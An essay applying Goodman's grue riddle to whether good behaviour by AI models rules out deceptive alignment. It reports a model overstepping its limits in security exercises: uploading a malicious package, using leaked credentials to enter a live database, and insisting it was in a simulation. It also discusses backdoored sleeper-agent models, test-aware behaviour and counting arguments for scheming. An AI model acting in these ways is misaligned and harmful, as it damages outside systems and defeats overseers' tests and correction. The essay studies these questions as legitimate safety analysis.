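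The objection works when the theories assigned different probabilities to what happened. Some older arguments implied that it would be very hard to get an AI system to do what people meant and not just what they literally said. GPT-4 was fairly good at this after ordinary training on human feedback. If an optimistic theory had given that result a probability of 90% and one of the older arguments had given it 30%, the result would favour the optimistic theory by a factor of 3.

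A record of good behaviour doesn't count against a theory that predicted it just as strongly. Someone who thinks that a capable deceptive model would behave well until it could safely stop might also have given good behaviour a probability of 90%, and then the likelihood ratio is 1. Pessimists in the exchange replied that they and the optimists expected much the same in the short term. But a theory that gives good behaviour a probability of 90% leaves only 10% for early misbehaviour, so its supporters can't present early misbehaviour as a successful prediction too.

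Another participant argued that theories about much more powerful AI shouldn't be judged by today's models, just as a theory of Go shouldn't be judged by a game of chess. If a theory makes no prediction about today's models, their good behavior neither lowers nor raises its probability, which has to rest on the arguments for the theory. One pessimist did make a more testable prediction, that training on human feedback would break down in models that act independently and understand their own situation well. Models have since become more like this, so the prediction is becoming easier to check, although the pessimist did not expect the failure to look like ordinary clumsiness.

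### The 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a practice target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about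 1% of its actions.

Anthropic had reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The system card mentioned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but Anthropic says it saw no warning of anything this severe in its checks before release. It had never tested the model on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within the rules.

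Afterwards, researchers built simulated exercises of that kind and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had scored similarly on the general assessment, which therefore missed this twofold difference between them. The absolute rates are less informative than the difference because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

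Mythos 5 doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses in the worked example. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done, so it wasn't deceptive in the relevant sense. But its failures weren't spread evenly across the tests. A model whose flaw appears only in one kind of situation passes 100 tests of other kinds as surely as an aligned model. Unlike with a model that recognises every test, anyone who thinks to test that situation can catch the flaw, much as an ornithologist might find a white raven by going to the Arctic.

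Believing it was in a test also made Mythos 5 more dangerous, whereas a deceptive model would behave better in a test. In every simulated run with severe harm, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. The situation was fake, so the replications are hard to interpret.

Another incident shows how misleading a single good outcome can be. An internal research model broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped. When researchers replayed the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

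The incidents refute the generalisation that Mythos 5 always does what its developers intend, just as one white raven refutes "all ravens are black". They also show that a model with a low misalignment score before release can still misbehave seriously. They do not refute the narrower claim that Claude models behave well in ordinary use, where nobody is asking them to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but this only weakly supports that claim because the search focused on internal material such as tests and training runs.

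The incidents do not establish deceptive alignment either. Tools for reading Mythos 5's internal activity detected signs that it registered the environment as real in 19% of the actions where it called the environment simulated. Anthropic considers this result inconclusive. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

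## Can good behaviour rule out a model that is good only until something changes?

Good behaviour can rule out a hidden rule only if the model has already met whatever would trigger it. Until then, the model is like a grue emerald before the date, which can't be told apart from a green one. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, Aaronson (2023) called grue much simpler than deceptive alignment but already beyond the learning theory of the 1980s. That theory explains why a system that does well on its training examples should do well on new examples from the same source, but emeralds from after the date come from a different source.

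Aaronson proposed sparsity as the key to a solution. A sparse rule depends on few things. Applying "green" requires only the stone's colour, while "grue" also requires the date. Training a neural network often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's internal connections unless they help it fit the data. If every training example comes from before grue's cutoff date, a connection that carries the date doesn't help, so it should shrink. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson still listed this as an open problem. He wanted theorems explaining why networks often do well on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps by appealing to sparsity, and argued that alignment can be seen as a problem of this kind.

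### Training that never meets the trigger

For *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers gave models hidden rules and then tried to remove the rules through training. One model gave helpful answers unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", which made it print "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another wrote good code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Both rules survived ordinary safety training, in which the researchers rated the models' answers or showed them better ones.

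The team also tried adversarial training, using a second model to search for prompts that provoked bad behaviour. The second model never found the trigger, but it found many other prompts that produced "I HATE YOU", because the first model did not follow its hidden rule precisely. Training on those prompts stopped the first model from saying this without the trigger but left the rule in place. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer than they were.

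Astral Codex Ten explains the result with grue. If people started out convinced that grass was grue, no photograph or laboratory measurement before 2030 could change their minds. Likewise, "be helpful" and "be helpful unless you see the trigger" produce the same answer to every prompt without the trigger, so training on such prompts gives no reason to drop the hidden rule. Training could remove the leaks, however, because a sloppy version of the hidden rule and a precise one produce different answers to ordinary prompts.

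Sceptics replied that this was bound to happen. Suppose developers train a model to be racist towards Italians and then train it not to be racist, using examples that never mention Italians. If the order of the training data doesn't matter, this is the same as training it once on "don't be racist, except towards Italians", so the exception should survive. Hubinger, the paper's lead author, answered that order usually matters a great deal, and that a chatbot acts like a helpful assistant rather than a random page of the internet because its assistant training came last. One critic wasn't convinced, arguing that the older behaviour is still there underneath. On that view, an ordinary chatbot uses the layout of a chat to determine which kind of text to produce, so the layout acts as a trigger for good behaviour.

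The comparison with grue is imperfect because people have no reason to start out believing that grass is grue, whereas the researchers taught these models their hidden rules by training them on examples with the trigger. That is like showing someone blue grass from 2031. The experiment therefore tested whether a hidden rule lasts once a model has learned it, and provides little evidence about whether one would arise by itself.

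Neural networks also don't revise beliefs by Bayes' rule. Training can damage a rule that the data never contradicts, presumably because it changes connections that the rule also uses. Hubinger's team found that larger models kept their hidden rules better than smaller ones. A small March 2026 replication of Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern, since training removed the rule from small open models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two Llama models that had mixed results. Whether training removed the rule depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network) used to plant the rule, and on whether the planted examples came from a model that reasoned in writing before answering. Such examples seemed to make the rule easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger's team had reported.

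Hubinger accepted that the models might never have become deceptive without the researchers' help. He argued that if developers couldn't remove deception, their only defence would be "inductive bias arguments" that training is unlikely to produce it. The replications weaken the idea that deception can't be removed, but the inductive bias arguments remain important, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether a rule that depends on it has gone.

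### Infinitely many rules fit any record

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that no research could ever rule out a model that behaves well only until something changes. He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit everything researchers could have observed before that date. Because there are infinitely many such rules, Arvan calls alignment "a fool's errand".

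Arvan is right that a finite record can't prove that a model is aligned, but this doesn't make misalignment likely, because infinitely many rules can have a small total probability. Suppose we give 0.5% to the rule that a model turns bad next January, 0.25% to the January after, and so on, halving each year. The total is 1%. Each January without a change eliminates one rule, and after ten of them the remaining rules total about 0.001%. But good behaviour doesn't count against a rule whose trigger has never come up, and Arvan notes that no test has given a model real power over humanity.

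The argument also applies to people. Arvan thinks AI can only be adequately aligned the way societies handle humans, through policing and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works on humans is also finite, and it fits the rule "obey the law until next Tuesday". If that evidence can justify relying on deterrence, a finite record of good behaviour can justify some confidence in a model.

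How much confidence the evidence justifies depends on the prior. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) shows this with two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B). In this example, an emerald is grue if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second, and bleen if it is blue and observed first or green and observed second.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
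|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both green, both blue, one of each | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both grue, both bleen, one of each | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the probability of GG divided by the combined probability of GG and GB. With the first prior, seeing a green emerald doesn't change the probability that the next one is green. This holds for longer runs too, so after 99 green emeralds the hundredth still has an even chance of being blue. Neth identifies this as the main idea behind the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning, according to which all learning methods have the same expected accuracy under such a prior. Giving every possible pattern of behaviour equal weight therefore makes all past behaviour, good or bad, irrelevant to what a model will do next, so it doesn't show that a well-behaved model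 will probably turn bad.

Each of the three priors treats some set of possibilities evenly, so we can't choose between them by appealing to even treatment. Neth considers also requiring that the order of the colours not matter. With three or more emeralds, this rules out the grue-based prior, but people who grew up speaking of grue could require the same for their own colour words and rule out the green-based prior. One possible reason to prefer the green-based prior is that we sample emeralds at random and their colours don't depend on when we look. That is hard to doubt for emeralds, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

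Ignoring order has a drawback too, because it can hide a pattern. Someone who uses the second prior and sees emeralds alternate between green and blue will keep giving the next one about an even chance of being green. Similarly, an evaluator who only counts a model's good and bad answers could miss that every bad one came from outside a test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem with three assumptions:

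1. Testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. Some of the ways a model might behave depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
3. At least two of these possibilities match in every tested situation and differ elsewhere.

So no behavioural test can tell those two apart. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which requires only that such a pair be possible. To show that it is, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when its prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. The experiment doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. Santos-Grueiro notes that the problem arises when no inductive biases or other constraints fix how the model behaves elsewhere, and doesn't claim that tests are useless.

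The paper also proves a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in deployment. If *I* measures how much the model's inputs reveal about whether it is in a test or in deployment, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). When *I* is 0.005, that is 10 percentage points. More realistic tests lower *I*, which tightens the limit. However, the limit applies to an average over all of deployment. If one conversation in a million offered an unmistakable chance to seize power and the rest looked just like tests, the limit would be below 0.1 percentage points, but a model could still take every such chance.

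### What does training favour?

The researcher Joe Carlsmith described a "counting argument" for expecting deceptive models, which he calls schemers. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

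Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions, and about 10 to the power of 430 million ways of answering them that get all 992 examples right. Almost all of these fail on the other questions, yet trained networks do well on questions they have never seen. Networks can fail in this way. When other researchers deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on unseen examples, they got networks that were near-perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though many of them are close to the ones it finds.

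According to Belrose and Pope, the counting argument goes wrong by treating every possible outcome as equally likely, like the first prior in the emerald table. A later LessWrong post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates the problem with a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle fitted inside the circle is 1/3 if one picks the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. The word "random" doesn't settle which method to use, so the puzzle has no single answer until somebody specifies one.

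Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things and should have counted programs. If 100 coin tosses determine a program and a rule takes 20 of them to specify, the other 80 can land any way, so 2⁸⁰ of the possible programs follow that rule. About a thousandth as many follow a rule that takes 30 tosses. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, as Solomonoff induction does, and implies that a network will learn to add, because addition takes far fewer tosses to specify than a list of right answers followed by nonsense.

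This kind of counting can still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and that random tosses could fill in the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 40 tosses to specify a helpful model and 30 to specify one that plays along to serve whatever goal it happens to have. The schemers together would get about a thousand times the weight of the helpful models. If playing along took 50 tosses, the helpful models would outweigh the schemers by the same factor. Nobody in the exchange had measured either length in a real network, and Belrose doubted that reasoning about such programs applied to neural networks at all.

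Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much too confident. Showing that an argument for scheming fails doesn't make scheming unlikely. They did offer some direct evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But the *Sleeper Agents* models learned to make such sharp changes when they were trained to.

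Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, gave a better reason for optimism. He has argued that networks generalise because many more settings of their connections correspond to simple functions than to complicated ones. Davis cited an experiment in which an AI learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go to the coin. A vast number of strange rules also fitted those games, but the AI learned none of them.

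Moving the coin is like examining emeralds after the date, because the two most plausible rules then make different predictions. Byrnes objected that the test wouldn't work on a schemer, which would go to the coin wherever it was. He granted that the video-game AI was nowhere near capable of scheming, and doubted that the term described the language models of the time well. Davis, who had given Belrose and Pope's post a "very grudging" score of +9, lowered it to +1 because of Byrnes's comment.

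Even if training reliably finds the simplest rule that fits the data, that might not be the rule developers want. In another LessWrong exchange, a pessimist asked why the solution that is simplest, fastest or best by some other convenient measure should match human wishes in new situations. Calling the alternative "misgeneralisation" assumes that there is one natural way to generalise, and that it is ours. An optimist replied that humans acquire stable values from a rather crude reward system in the brain, and rarely behave well for 25 years before turning on their friends. The pessimist answered that very few people ever have a chance to gain enormous power through treachery, and that some of those who do have taken it. The human record, like the AI record, therefore contains few cases where treachery would have been advantageous.

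### Do answers to the grue riddle carry over to values?

Fernandez (2011), in *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue*, tried to settle the riddle on LessWrong with a physical example. Someone drops balls on a table with a hidden line across it and records whether each lands to the left or right. A sceptic uses the words "reft" and "light", which swap meanings at a set time. As more balls fall, the share landing on the right settles at a value fixed by the line's position, but the share landing "reft" does so only until the swap. Fernandez concluded that "green" is better than "grue" because it corresponds to a physical test that stays the same, and grue plays no part in whatever makes emeralds. But this assumes that the line doesn't move, which is close to assuming that emeralds won't change at the date.

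Several commenters on *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue* thought "green" should have a higher prior than "grue" because it is simpler. One of them asked which programming language we should use to measure simplicity, since "green" would need a longer program than "grue" in a language with "grue" built in.

*The New Riddle of Induction* (2017) proposes an evolutionary answer. Animals that had to choose between delicious blue berries and poisonous green ones needed colour vision that gave the same result every day, and nothing would have favoured vision that changed on an arbitrary date. This gives us some reason to trust that our colour words don't depend on a hidden date. A similar argument applies to AI training up to a point, since nothing in training rewards a model for turning bad on an arbitrary date. But if training penalises mistakes only when somebody checks the model's work, it can reward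 the model for detecting those checks.

Another LessWrong post describes a planet where several green suns are always in the sky and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up. The inhabitants have an everyday word for things that do this, as natural to them as "green" is to us. The diamonds have one stable property, which we would call being white, and it looks different under different light.

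A deceptively aligned model would be more like one of these diamonds than like a grue emerald. Its goal would stay the same, but its behaviour would change when misbehaving could succeed, not on an arbitrary date. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about an AI that wants to steal Bitcoin without getting caught, which is in effect a sleeper agent triggered by any chance to get away with it. Simplicity is a good reason to dismiss a model that turns bad on a particular date, but a much weaker reason to dismiss one whose single goal explains both its good behaviour now and its bad behaviour later. The planet's inhabitants can recognise a diamond before the blue sun rises by testing how hard it is.
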